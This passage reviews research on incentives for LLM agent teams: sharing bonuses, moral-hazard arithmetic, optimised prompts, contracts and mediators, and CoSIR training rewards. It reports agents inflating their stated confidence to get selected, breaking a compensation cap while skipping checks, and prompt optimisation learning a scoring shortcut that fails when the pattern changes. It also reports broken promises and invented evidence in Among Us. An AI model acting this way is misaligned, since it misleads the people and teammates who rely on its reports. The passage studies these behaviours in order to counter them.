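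Agents that compete for a reader's attention may also exaggerate. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had six agents propose answers and state how confident they were, and a coordinator passed on the two answers with the highest stated confidence. When the prompt offered a payoff for being selected, the agents raised their stated confidence by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a score for accurate confidence reduced the increase to 0.070, but about half of the eligible agents still raised their stated confidence enough to pass the cutoff.

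Zhou and colleagues explain why such a score isn't enough. If selection is worth b, and overstating confidence by d costs η·d², where η is the weight of the accuracy score, exaggerating pays whenever

b > η·d².

With b = 0.1 and η = 1, an agent that needs to add 0.2 to its confidence loses 0.04 and gains 0.1, so it ends up 0.06 ahead. A sharing bonus would create the same incentive to exaggerate if the sender could decide which of its own messages counted as important.

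Other agents have neglected checks that didn't help them meet their stated targets. In *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), customer-service agents could each grant compensation up to their own limit, while a shared cap limited the total for each customer. The teams broke the cap in 47 of 60 runs. Under stronger performance pressure, agents made larger payments and checked the customer's payment history less often. After the researchers changed the workflow's controls, none of 20 new runs broke the cap. An agent that earns a bonus for each piece it shares might similarly stop checking whether its information is correct, so software should do the checking where it can.

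### Paying for true, new and needed information

In the sharing experiment, agents earned the bonus only for truthful deliveries, which was easy to enforce because the software could check each piece against its correct value. If every delivery had earned the bonus, it would have given agents a reason to send something but no reason to send a true value rather than a false one, and a false value would still have hurt the recipient.

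Checking every message can be expensive in real work. Zhou and colleagues instead check a random sample and scale up the payment to match. If software checks one delivery in ten and pays $10,000 for each one it finds to be true, a true delivery still earns

0.1 × $10,000 = $1,000

on average, and a false one earns nothing. The agents must not know in advance which messages will be checked. It is also unclear whether they would work out the average for themselves. In the experiment that tested this design on language models, a tool showed the agents the expected payoff of each possible report.

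A builder also needs a record of what each teammate already has, so that only new information earns a bonus. In free text, agents could collect extra bonuses by rewording a fact or splitting it across several messages. Tying the bonus to items on a fixed list, such as a test result or a version number, prevents most of this.

Deciding whether the information was needed is harder. The simplest rule is to pay only for answers to requests, but then two agents can earn bonuses by asking each other for things they don't need. This rule also discourages agents from sending warnings that nobody knew to ask for. Alternatively, the bonus could be paid only when the recipient uses the information in finished work. Senders would then earn nothing for useless messages, but they would have to wait for their bonuses and depend on the recipient's competence. On a GPT-4.1-mini team, which finished about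 one task per agent, hardly any agents would earn a bonus.

If reading takes little effort and the information stays useful, as in the sharing experiment, a builder can reward every piece that is true and new without checking whether it was needed. Otherwise, the recipient or software should decide what was needed, not the sender. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) uses a more precise method that measures how much a message improves its listeners' chances of choosing correctly, although an invented fact can improve them too. If helping uses an agent's own time or resources, as in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), the bonus also has to make up for what the agent gives up.

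Each agent writing release notes could earn a point when a teammate's finished notes include a fact it sent. The fact would have to match the change log or the test results and be new to the teammate. An agent could earn the point immediately for warning about a change that breaks another component, because the team needs the warning before anyone finishes writing.

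## Setting the reward when helping has a cost

In the sharing experiment, the sender gave up nothing by making a delivery, so in theory any bonus above zero should have been enough. Other kinds of help take an agent away from its own work. For example, an agent on the release team might have to stop writing its own notes and run a slow test to see whether its change breaks the payments component. If the bonus is too small to make up for the lost work, an agent that looks after its own score still has no reason to help.

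Economists call this problem moral hazard in teams. Bengt Holmström analysed it in 1982 for people who share what they produce together while nobody can see how hard each of them works. Suppose that one member's extra effort raises the team's output by ΔY and costs that member c, and that the member receives a share α of the output. The effort is worthwhile for the team if

ΔY > c,

but for the member only if

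α·ΔY > c.

An effort that costs a member 3 and adds 10 to the team's output is good for the team. But if that member receives a quarter of the output, they get back only 2.5 and end up 0.5 worse off.

Holmström showed that when a team divides exactly what it produces among its members, no way of dividing it generally solves the free-rider problem. The shares have to add up to one, so raising one member's share lowers another's. The team needs something else, such as monitoring, penalties or outside money.

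### A game in which warnings cost something

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Dane Malenfant turns this theory into a text game for language models. In the basic version, two agents each have a case with four options. Each agent can see what its options are worth, but one option is unsafe, and only its teammate can find out which. In the paper's example, agent 1's options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and agent 2's are worth 11, 10, 7 and 5. The options worth 13 and 11 are unsafe.

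The game has three steps:

1. Each agent either answers an easy question about its own case, which earns a local reward of 0.35, or pays a query cost of 0.10 to learn which of its teammate's options is unsafe. It can't do both.
2. An agent that made a query can post a warning on a shared board.
3. Each agent chooses an option in its own case. It earns 0.15 for choosing the best safe one, and another 0.50 if its teammate also does so.

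If both agents query and post warnings, each earns 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.55. If neither does, both mistakenly choose the unsafe option and keep only their local reward of 0.35. If just one queries, it gets −0.10 while its teammate gets 0.50.

Helping therefore gains an agent 0.05 if its teammate also helps and loses it 0.45 if the teammate doesn't, so an agent must be more than 90% sure that its teammate will help before helping has the higher expected reward. With a query cost between 0.15 and 0.30, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both agents do better if both help than if neither does, but each gets more by not helping, whatever the other does. Above 0.30, both agents do worse when they help each other than when neither helps.

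### The share at which helping pays

To study the reward without the question of trust, Malenfant replaced the teammate with a script that always did its part. The team then succeeded if the tested agent made the query and failed if it didn't. Success was worth w_T = 0.50 per agent, or n·w_T in total for n agents, and the tested agent received a share α of that total. A query cost the agent the fee k and the local reward w_L = 0.35 that it gave up. (The 0.15 for its own choice came either way.) Helping leaves the agent better off if

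n·α·w_T > w_L + k,

so the share at which it breaks even is

α* = (w_L + k) / (n·w_T) = (0.35 + k) / (2 × 0.50) = 0.35 + k.

With the usual fee of 0.10, the agent needs a share of 0.45. Suppose it has only 0.30. Helping then brings it 0.30 and costs it 0.45. The team gains 1.00, so the help is well worth having, but the agent needs a bonus b that fills the gap:

b > w_L + k − n·α·w_T = 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15.

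An agent that helps loses more from the work it could have done instead than from the fee. A reward of 0.12, chosen by looking only at the fee, may therefore be too small to get any agent to help.

Raising the shares stops working once they would add up to more than the whole reward. With a fee of 0.20, each of two agents would need a share of 0.55, for a total of 1.10. Mutual help would still leave each agent with 0.45 instead of 0.35, but no division of the reward can make helping the better choice for both. This is a simple case of Holmström's result. A bonus written into a prompt avoids this limit because the builder doesn't have to take the money from anyone.

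Teammates who may fail to help raise the price. If each of the others does its part with an independent probability p, the break-even share becomes

α* = (w_L + k) / (n·w_T·p^(n−1)).

With two agents, a fee of 0.10 and a probability p = 0.8 that the other agent helps, an agent needs a share above 0.56, instead of 0.45, to gain by helping without a bonus. An agent with a share of 0.30 needs a bonus above 0.21. A bonus above 0.45 covers the whole cost of helping, so an agent gains by helping whatever it expects the other to do. In a team of ten with equal shares, each of the other nine would have to be about 98.8% reliable for an agent to gain by helping without a bonus.

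### How the models of 2026 responded

Malenfant tested 67 combinations of fee and share, and each model made 45 decisions per combination. The prompt showed both payoffs and told the agent to decide based on its own. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which each model helped.

| Model | All cases where helping lost | Helping lost 0.05 | Exact tie | Helping gained 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
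| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.9 | 100.0 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3 | 14.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2 | 66.9 | 79.3 | 99.3 |
| Fable 5 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Sol, Opus and Nvidia's Nemotron switched very close to the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024. The differences between these errors mean little, because the tested shares near the boundary were 0.05 apart and Malenfant estimated each switching point by drawing a straight line between them. An agent that followed the theory perfectly would still show an error of 0.025 if it always or never helped at an exact tie.

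Opus fits the theory only near the break-even point. It helped in 14.8% of decisions when helping meant a net loss of 0.05, and in about 59% when the loss was larger. A bonus calculated from the formula should work on Sol and Nemotron, which never helped at a loss, while Fable hardly needed one.

The models that helped at a loss understood the payoffs. When asked separately which action earned more, every model answered correctly at least 99.7% of the time. Fable typically acknowledged the loss and then refused to "trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain". But the prompt asked for a one-line rationale that included a check on safety or format, and the missing fact was a hazard. Both may have encouraged the models to put the teammate first. An agent that accepts a loss to prevent an unsafe choice may not do so to help a teammate find a sales figure.

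Fable's generosity also disappeared in the full game, where two copies of a model had to query, warn and choose for themselves. The next table shows how often agents queried at different fees.

| Fee | Sol | Opus | Nemotron | Muse | Fable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 48.9% | 76.7% | 55.6% |
| 0.10 | 98.9% | 90.0% | 38.9% | 47.8% | 26.7% |
| 0.15 | 98.9% | 86.7% | 35.6% | 52.2% | 5.6% |
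| 0.20 | 77.8% | 53.3% | 31.1% | 53.3% | 1.1% |
| 0.30 | 70.0% | 45.6% | 20.0% | 7.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.40 | 4.4% | 13.3% | 24.4% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

At a fee of 0.15, Fable helped in 5.6% of cases, and its teams failed at every fee, including zero. One possible reason is that in the scripted version, Fable's query was certain to save the teammate and its silence was certain to harm it, whereas in the full game a query may achieve nothing. An agent in the full game that expects little help from its copy has little to gain by offering any. Fable also gave many answers in the wrong form, which would have spoiled some rounds even if the agents had been willing to help.

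Muse had that problem more severely. The share of its agents that kept to the required format fell from 72% to 3% as the fee rose, and they never earned the local reward. So Muse wasn't choosing its own task over its teammate's, and a larger bonus probably wouldn't have fixed the problem.

Sol helped more often than its private payoff predicts. Above a fee of 0.15, an agent does better by not helping, even if it trusts its teammate completely. Yet Sol helped in at least 70% of cases up to a fee of 0.30, the point at which mutual help no longer benefits the team. This could be because Sol considered the joint result, or because it expected its teammate, a copy of itself, to reason the same way. Sol might be less confident of that in a mixed team.

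A builder can raise the team's reward instead of rewarding each act of help. When the reward for success went from 0.20 to 0.40 per agent at a fee of 0.10, Sol's rate of helping rose from 0% to 90% and Opus's from 2% to 89%, but Fable's rose only from 0% to 3%.

### When the reward leads agents around the help

The previous results come from fixed prompts. Malenfant also improved the prompts with GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its own attempts and their scores and then rewrites its instructions. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its agents' queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

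The unsafe option was the most valuable one in every case in the game, including both cases of the printed example. The new prompts therefore told agents to treat the most valuable option as unsafe and take the next one. This was the best possible policy under the game's scoring, because an agent that follows it saves the fee and can also collect the local reward, for a total of 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1.00 instead of 0.55.

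The optimised teams also did badly once the pattern changed. They succeeded 12.5% of the time when Malenfant placed the unsafe option at random, and never when he made the least valuable option the unsafe one. With its original prompt, Muse succeeded in 89.1% of the first set of games and 100% of the second.

The Opus results show why team success can't reveal such a shortcut. Three separate optimisations each produced a prompt with 100% success. One prompt always led to the query, and its success rate stayed at 100% under both changes. The other two almost never led to the query, and their success rates collapsed as Muse's had.

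Malenfant addresses this with CREDIT, which changes how the optimiser scores a prompt. For each case, it creates "twins" that agents see as identical but that have different unsafe options, so no rule based on visible values can solve them all. It then replays the game with and without the query. An agent gets credit only if, in every twin, it queries and the query beats the best alternative after counting the fee and the lost local reward. The optimiser first works on the query, the warning and the final choice separately, then together.

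With CREDIT, Muse and Opus made every query and succeeded in every game, whichever option was unsafe. OLMo-7B, a much smaller model, reached 42.2% success in the original game, compared with 2.9% after ordinary GEPA. It queried almost every time but often failed to use the warnings.

The credit formula may matter less than the twins and the separate stages. If an uninformed teammate happens to guess right in one twin, the team earns 0.775 per agent without the query and 0.55 with it. The query then gets no credit, however much it helps in the other twins. All three Opus prompts had this result in the final stage of optimisation.

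CREDIT can also teach agents to help when nobody needs it. When the least valuable option is the unsafe one, the obvious choice is already correct, but Opus still accepted the penalty for every query. The method also requires a test environment where the builder can change the hidden facts and rerun the same situation. The release team would have to plant a fault in the payments component of one copy of the project and leave the other copy sound.

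### The same stakes in different units

All the payoffs in Malenfant's game are fractions of a point, which can be a problem with models that react to the size of the numbers.

Han and colleagues rescaled the payoffs in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27% of decisions at one scale and 91% at another. Cooperation rates varied across scales by 24 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Nano, 19 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 8 to 10 for Qwen3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5. The largest shifts came at the lowest stakes.

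Instructions can also have the opposite of their intended effect when payoffs are small. When no payoff exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more after reading "You are selfish" than after reading "You are cooperative". At larger stakes, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told they were cooperative, GPT showed no clear difference, and Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when told they were selfish. The game described its payoffs as penalties in a criminal interrogation, which may have confused the models about what a selfish player should do.

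Sol and Nemotron handled fractions almost perfectly in the scripted game, so difficulty with fractions is specific to particular models and prompts. Writing the payoffs as whole numbers avoids the range where that difficulty was worst.

### Contracts, mediators, reputation and repetition

A bonus works only if someone can give it and check that the help was real. When agents work for different owners, there may be no such person, and each agent may be instructed to look after its own owner's interests.

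Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues compared four arrangements for this situation in *CoopEval* (2026). They told six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. None of the arrangements adds points from outside. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the score after a simulated selection process in which better-scoring models gradually replaced the others.

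| Arrangement | How it works | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One game, no further rules | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again with 80% probability and see the last three rounds | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation | Players change partners and see the new partner's record | 0.321 | – |
| Extended reputation | They also see the records of earlier partners | 0.227 | – |
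| Mediation | Players can let a third party with a published plan choose for them | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on what each does | 0.801 | 0.999 |

In this benchmark's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector transfer an amount t to the cooperator. Against a cooperator, a player then gets 3 − t by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Against a defector, a player gets 1 by defecting and t by cooperating. Cooperation is the better choice in both cases if t is above 1.

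A mediator can achieve the same result without payments. It could cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and two players who delegate get 2 each.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediation, repetition and extended reputation can all sustain full cooperation among rational players, though repetition and extended reputation do so only if further rounds are likely enough. The gaps in the table therefore come from how the models used these mechanisms. With reputation, models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. A few defectors can ruin a reputation system, because a player who punishes one gets a bad record too. Extended reputation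 should let others see why that player defected, but the extra information made results slightly worse.

Each player proposed a contract or mediator, and the group voted on the proposals. This usually worked because the group needed only one good proposal. However, the less capable models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which explains much of the mediator's lower score before selection.

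Contracts can also give one agent more of the gains than another. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged a payoff of 1.138, which is higher than the payoff from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". An owner should therefore check its own agent's payoff from a contract as well as the total.

A contract also needs enforcement, since agents' promises are unreliable. In the contribution game of *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Qwen made 143 explicit promises, such as how much it would contribute, and broke 13.3% of them. *From Apology to Action* (2026) compared words with payments after one player had exploited another. Some models wrote about restoring trust and then defected again. GPT-5.5 paid compensation in 29 of 30 such trials, and mutual cooperation followed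 every time, though the experiment can't show whether the payment caused it.

Software can enforce a contract about recorded actions. A contract in ordinary language is more flexible, but someone has to interpret it. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents negotiate before they move, and a language model acts as the judge. A vague clause could fail even if both sides meant to keep it.

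### Rewards for agents that work in sequence

Another option is to build the payment for helping into the team's reward. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, did this for teams in which agents work one after another and the last agent's answer counts as the team's. They call the method MAC-SPGG. Agent i receives

R_i = −ℓ_i + (ρ/n)·C − P·[C < B] + γ·(c_i/B)·C.

Here ℓ_i is the cost of the agent's own work, C is the quality of the final answer, and ρ/n sets the agent's equal share of it. If C falls below a threshold B, every agent receives a penalty P. The last term is a bonus that grows with both C and c_i, the quality of the agent's own contribution. The bonus is small if the agent's good work doesn't help the team, or if the agent relies on the others.

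Liang and colleagues prove that with large enough values of ρ, γ and P, rational agents all contribute and the team succeeds. But one of their conditions is that ρ/n exceeds the highest cost of an extra unit of quality. This means an agent's equal share of the reward for each extra unit must already be worth more than the unit costs to produce. Under moral hazard, it isn't. The proof therefore applies to teams with a large shared reward, and doesn't show that a small bonus can make up for a shared reward that is too small.

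The experiments used the reward to train a small controller for each of three older models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. When each agent saw only its predecessor's work, the team answered 93% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly with the method and 79% without it. Most of this improvement made up for what the team had lost by working together, since its strongest member, Qwen3-8B, scored 89% alone with a simple prompt and 92% with a few worked examples.

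The order of the agents mattered more than the reward. With the same method, the team scored 95% when Qwen went last and 66% when the smallest model did. A builder should put a capable agent at the end before adjusting the rewards.

### When a small bonus has to give way

Suppose an agent on the release team can either earn 3 points for its own notes this turn or spend 1 point on a test that the payments agent needs. A clean release is worth 10 points, split equally among four agents. By helping, the agent gives up 3 points and spends 1 to gain a share of 2.5, so the bonus for helping has to exceed 1.5. If there is a 20% chance that someone else's mistake will spoil the release anyway, the expected share falls to 2 points, and the bonus has to exceed 2.

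That calculation assumes the test is needed. When Malenfant placed the unsafe options at random, a warning changed the best choice in only about 27% of cases. If the same were true of the test, it would gain the team about 2.7 points on average but use up 4. The builder should then leave out the bonus and find a way to spot the risky changes for fewer points.

If agents can't rely on each other, the simplest remedy is a bonus that covers the full 4 points. But that bonus is no longer small, and it makes running needless tests as attractive as finishing the notes. A mediator may be better if no agent benefits unless all four act. In this team, the mediator could be a lead agent that assigns the tests once all the agents have agreed to run theirs.

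If the payments agent belongs to another company, the builder can't offer a bonus. That agent gains 2.5 points from a clean release, so it could promise the helper 1.7 points for the test result. The helper would gain a net 0.2 points and the payments agent 0.8, with no outside money. Both owners would need software that transfers the points when the result arrives. If the same two agents work together on every release, repetition may be enough to sustain cooperation without enforcement. If each release brings a new partner, a public record of past help would be a weak substitute for a contract.

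## Training models to share useful information

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to change the model itself. The model writes several possible responses, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the best ones more likely. The prompt doesn't have to mention the reward, and the new behaviour can persist in tasks that offer no reward. A sharing bonus described in a prompt leaves the model unchanged and can't affect an agent whose prompt doesn't mention it.

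Training can reinforce only behaviour that the model already shows occasionally or that somebody demonstrates, whereas an agent can act on a bonus the first time it reads about it in a prompt. Training also requires someone to decide how much each message was worth.

### Measuring what a message is worth

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* presents CoSIR, a method that trains models on a task simple enough that the value of each message can be calculated. Two to four agents have to choose the best of four options. Each option has five attributes rated poor (−1), average (0) or good (+1), and the option with the highest total is the best. Each agent sees only part of the table of ratings, so they have to share ratings and ask for missing ones.

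A program looks at all the complete tables that fit the ratings an agent has seen or heard, and calculates how often each option wins. If P_i is the resulting probability of the right option for agent i, the team surprisal is

Φ = −(log₂ P_1 + log₂ P_2 + … + log₂ P_n).

A message is worth the amount by which it lowers Φ, measured in bits.

In the paper's example, only agent 1 knows that Option A has a safety rating of +1. Agents 2 and 3 each give the right option a probability of 1/4 before they hear this and 1/2 afterwards. The surprisal for each of them falls from −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits to −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit, so the message is worth 2 bits in total.

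That is a large effect for one rating. A listener who knows nothing gives each option a probability of 25%. Learning that the right option has one good rating raises its probability to about 42% by the same formula, a gain of 0.75 bits.

Each message has a 30% chance of not reaching a given listener, so the training reward counts only 0.7 of its value. The program also subtracts 0.01 for each rating as a reading cost. In the example, agent 1 earns

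0.7 × 2 − 0.01 = 1.39.

### Keeping out repetition and invention

An agent could also lower team surprisal by inventing a rating that happens to favour the right option. CoSIR therefore rewards only true ratings that the speaker either saw in its own part of the table or heard from a teammate.

| What the agent states | Reward |
|---|---|
| A true rating that it knows and listeners need | 0.7 × bits gained − 0.01 |
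| A rating that every listener already has | −0.01 |
| A true rating that makes the right option look worse for now | −0.01 |
| A teammate's false rating, repeated accurately | −0.01 |
| A made-up rating | −0.05, or worse if it misleads listeners |

An earlier experiment lacked such a check. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to play *Among Us*, a game in which crewmates try to identify an impostor. Speakers earned a reward when their messages increased teammates' suspicion of the real impostor. Combined with training in interpreting messages, this reward doubled the crewmates' win rate compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, though most of the improvement came from the training in interpreting messages. The crewmates also often made up evidence to convince each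 other.

### Rewards for asking and for using the answer

In CoSIR, an agent earns up to two bits when it makes a request, whether or not a teammate answers. The amount depends on how much a truthful answer would lower team surprisal. The agent loses 0.10 for asking for a rating that it already has or that nobody has. It also loses 0.10 on each turn that it can answer a request but doesn't, which gives it a reason to follow the same rule as in "Optimal Policy" and send what teammates ask for.

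Each agent also chooses an option privately and adds up the ratings it knows. Its reward is the probability that its choice is right, given what it has seen and heard, plus the fraction of the four totals it got right. An agent that ignores a teammate's report will usually get a total wrong, but one that reasons correctly from a false report keeps its full reward.

During training, one model plays every agent on the team. On each turn, it writes 16 candidate messages for the same situation. The program scores them all and picks one at random to continue the conversation. The models rarely asked useful questions at first, so the researchers added a few examples whenever a question was the best move.

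### Results on unseen tasks

The researchers trained three small models and tested them on seven other team tasks, including maths problems and questions whose evidence was split between agents. They also trained each model on the same rating tables, rewarding only the final outcome. The table shows the sum of the seven scores, each out of 100.

| Model | Total before training | Gain with CoSIR | Gain with outcome reward only |
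|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 352.60 | 31.85 | 11.12 |
| Qwen3-4B | 333.17 | 24.70 | 1.74 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 208.02 | 27.92 | 3.06 |

CoSIR's gains average 3.5 to 4.6 points per task. Each model improved on all seven tasks, though sometimes by less than a point. The spread between test runs implies a standard error of roughly 4 to 7 points on each total gain, so CoSIR's gains are clearly more than noise, but the outcome-only gains may be noise. However, the repeated runs seem to test a single trained copy of each model, so they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated. Scores on standard tests of maths, knowledge and instruction following changed by less than one point.

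Trained agents shared more on HiddenBench, where a team has to pool private facts to make the right choice. The proportion of private facts they disclosed rose from 68.5% to 74.3% for Qwen3-8B, from 24.5% to 33.9% for Qwen3-4B, and from 9.9% to 15.3% for Gemma.

Yet when a language model labelled the conversations using the failure taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues, it found information withholding in 18.5% of them before training and 18.7% after. Repeated steps didn't become less common either (85.1% before, 85.6% after), despite the penalty for repetition. By the same labels, agents ignored teammates' input less often (26.3% before, 22.8% after) and went ahead without needed clarification less often (36.4% before, 32.0% after).

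The two results on sharing can both be right, because one is based on individual facts and the other on whole conversations. The judge also probably misses many silent omissions. Even after training, Gemma's agents left about 85% of their private facts on HiddenBench unsaid, although the pooled withholding rate was under 19%. Training may therefore have reduced omissions without reducing the number of conversations a judge would label as withholding.

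### When an outcome reward is enough

When the reward depends only on the outcome, every message in a successful conversation gets the same credit, including useless ones. An agent can therefore learn to leave the work to its teammates. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes such "lazy agents" as a persistent problem when training teams of agents.

Outcome rewards can work much better than they did in the comparison with CoSIR. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on financial questions in which each agent held one fact needed for the answer. The reward depended only on the team's final answer. On 40 new questions, the average score rose from 25.5% to 40.8%, and the share of conversations in which every agent spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%.

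Talking more didn't clearly lead the agents to share more of the necessary facts on these questions. But the trained teams reached a final answer more often, so some of the gain probably came from fixing a competence failure.

Transfer was also weak in a related experiment. After teams of the same model trained on questions about contracts, every agent spoke in all 26 conversations about mergers, up from 20, but the teams' score rose only from 5.12% to 5.58%. An outcome reward may therefore work best when the training tasks closely resemble the real ones. The outcome-only teams in the CoSIR comparison had to apply what they learned from rating tables to very different problems.

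In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) give each message its own credit without a rating table. They return to the point where an agent wrote a message, substitute an alternative, and let the team finish several times. A message gets more credit if the runs that include it end better than those with the alternatives. With this method, a two-agent team built on Qwen3-4B solved 82.8% of the problems in a standard maths test, compared with 74.5% when every message shared the credit for the outcome.

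This method needs a record of everything the agents read and a final answer that software can check. It also works poorly for early messages in long chains. Chen and colleagues tested its reliability by splitting the reruns in half and checking whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. For the first message, the correlation between the halves was 0.64 in a chain of two agents and 0.01 in a chain of ten, where the choice of first message hardly affected the result.

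### Giving the supplier a share of the credit

How a reward is divided can matter as much as its total. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) showed this in the cooking game *Overcooked*. The players that learned were small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, not language models. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, only helped write the code that calculated their rewards.

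In one kitchen, a counter separates two chefs. The supplier has the ingredients and must pass them across to the cook, who puts them in the pot. Each useful ingredient placed in the pot earned the cook 4.5 points and the supplier 1.5. Urgun and Gungor then gave all 6 points to the cook and changed nothing else in the reward programme.

The team's score from delivering soup fell from about 68 to 0.4. The chefs put 2.1 useful ingredients in the pot per game instead of 13.8, because the supplier had almost stopped passing them. The score fell similarly with a simpler, hand-written reward, from 65.6 to 0.4. Each result is an average of five training runs, and the score fell in every run.

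The supplier still had a reason to cooperate, because each correct soup earned 20 points, split equally between the chefs. But untrained chefs almost never deliver a correct soup by chance, so the supplier had little opportunity to learn that passing ingredients would eventually earn points. A language model given the same rules in a prompt could infer this before its first move.

The effect depends on each agent learning from its own reward. If the training software adds the two rewards together and trains both chefs on the total, it makes no difference who gets the 6 points.

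By default, only the agent that submits a task in the sharing experiment earns revenue. Agents trained on that revenue alone might never learn to send pieces of information to others. CoSIR avoids this by crediting the sender for how much its message helps the listeners.

### Training compared with a better prompt

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that training would replace prompts that assign fixed roles to agents. Prompts such as "let's think step by step" became unnecessary once developers had trained models to reason, and Epoch expected the same to happen to prompts about teamwork. An agent that knows the details of a task can also divide it better than a designer who has to fix the roles in advance. Epoch expected that within a year or two leading laboratories would announce models trained to coordinate.

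According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 to direct up to 100 subagents, rewarding it for task performance, working in parallel, and finishing subtasks. This reward trains the lead agent to divide up work, but doesn't directly reward agents for telling each other what they know.

Prompts are still useful. Explicit rules greatly improved Claude Opus 5's results in the simulated clinic, but more elaborate prompting isn't always better. The CoSIR researchers also tested two methods that add steps before each message, such as writing private notes about what teammates know or having a draft reviewed. These methods changed the total score by anywhere from −19.55 to +12.06 points and used two or three model calls per turn. The researchers didn't test a short list of rules like "Optimal Policy", so it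 is unclear whether CoSIR would beat one.

Many builders can't train their models because they lack access to the weights or to a provider that offers suitable training. Of the eight models that Yadav and colleagues tested, only DeepSeek-R1 has public weights, and it is far larger than the models trained with CoSIR. But anyone who can write the prompt can add a protocol or a bonus.

Training small models takes a modest amount of computing. A full CoSIR run took about 15 hours on hardware that included two Nvidia H100 processors and four Intel Gaudi 2 accelerators. Designing the task and the scoring program probably takes more effort. A builder who switches to a newer model can reuse a prompt but has to repeat the training.

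It is also uncertain whether training would help with a model like o3, which bargained over information and did not answer more requests when ordered to share. In the CoSIR tests, small models learned to mention more of what they knew, but none of those models deliberately held information back.

For the team writing release notes, a builder should therefore start with the prompt. Training is worth considering if the team uses an open model, does the same kind of work often, and still leaves out important facts. The builder could then create practice releases with known faults and reward each agent for true warnings that its teammates need. Without these, the builder would have to train on rating tables and hope the habit of sharing carries over to release notes.

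## Checking that an improvement is real and holds in larger teams

A team that does better after a change to its prompt may have had a lucky set of runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, had single agents attempt the same 500 programming tasks ten times in each of twelve set-ups. The best and worst runs within a set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation remained even when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was set to zero. Two runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text, and a small difference in wording could lead an agent to search differently and reach a different result.

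A team has even more ways to diverge, because an early refusal stays in a teammate's message history for the rest of the run. The results of agents in the same run are therefore not independent. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a standard formula for this problem, in which N agents whose results have a correlation of ρ are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

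independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, a team of ten counts as 1.8 agents, and five runs count as about nine agents instead of fifty. A builder should therefore compare whole runs.

### Gains and their margins of error

Yadav and colleagues report five runs per condition and a 95% interval for each average. The margin of a gain combines the margins of both averages. For o3-mini with the explicit protocol, it is

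√(17.3² + 7.9²) ≈ 19.0 tasks.

The table shows the intervals for three models and the gains calculated in this way.

| Model | Ordinary runs | Protocol | Bonus | Gain from protocol | Gain from bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 85.5 to 120.1 | 120.9 to 136.7 | 113.1 to 132.9 | 26.0 ± 19.0 | 20.2 ± 19.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 122.4 to 141.6 | 135.7 to 143.9 | 101.2 to 150.4 | 7.8 ± 10.4 | −6.2 ± 26.4 |
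| o3 | 31.8 to 37.0 | 49.0 to 76.6 | 89.2 to 110.8 | 28.4 ± 14.0 | 65.6 ± 11.1 |

For o3-mini, the protocol's confidence interval starts just above the end of the ordinary one, so the gain is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The result for the bonus is less clear because its interval overlaps the ordinary one. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* warns that results with overlapping intervals can still differ significantly, and recommends testing the difference directly. The direct calculation puts the gain from the bonus barely above zero.

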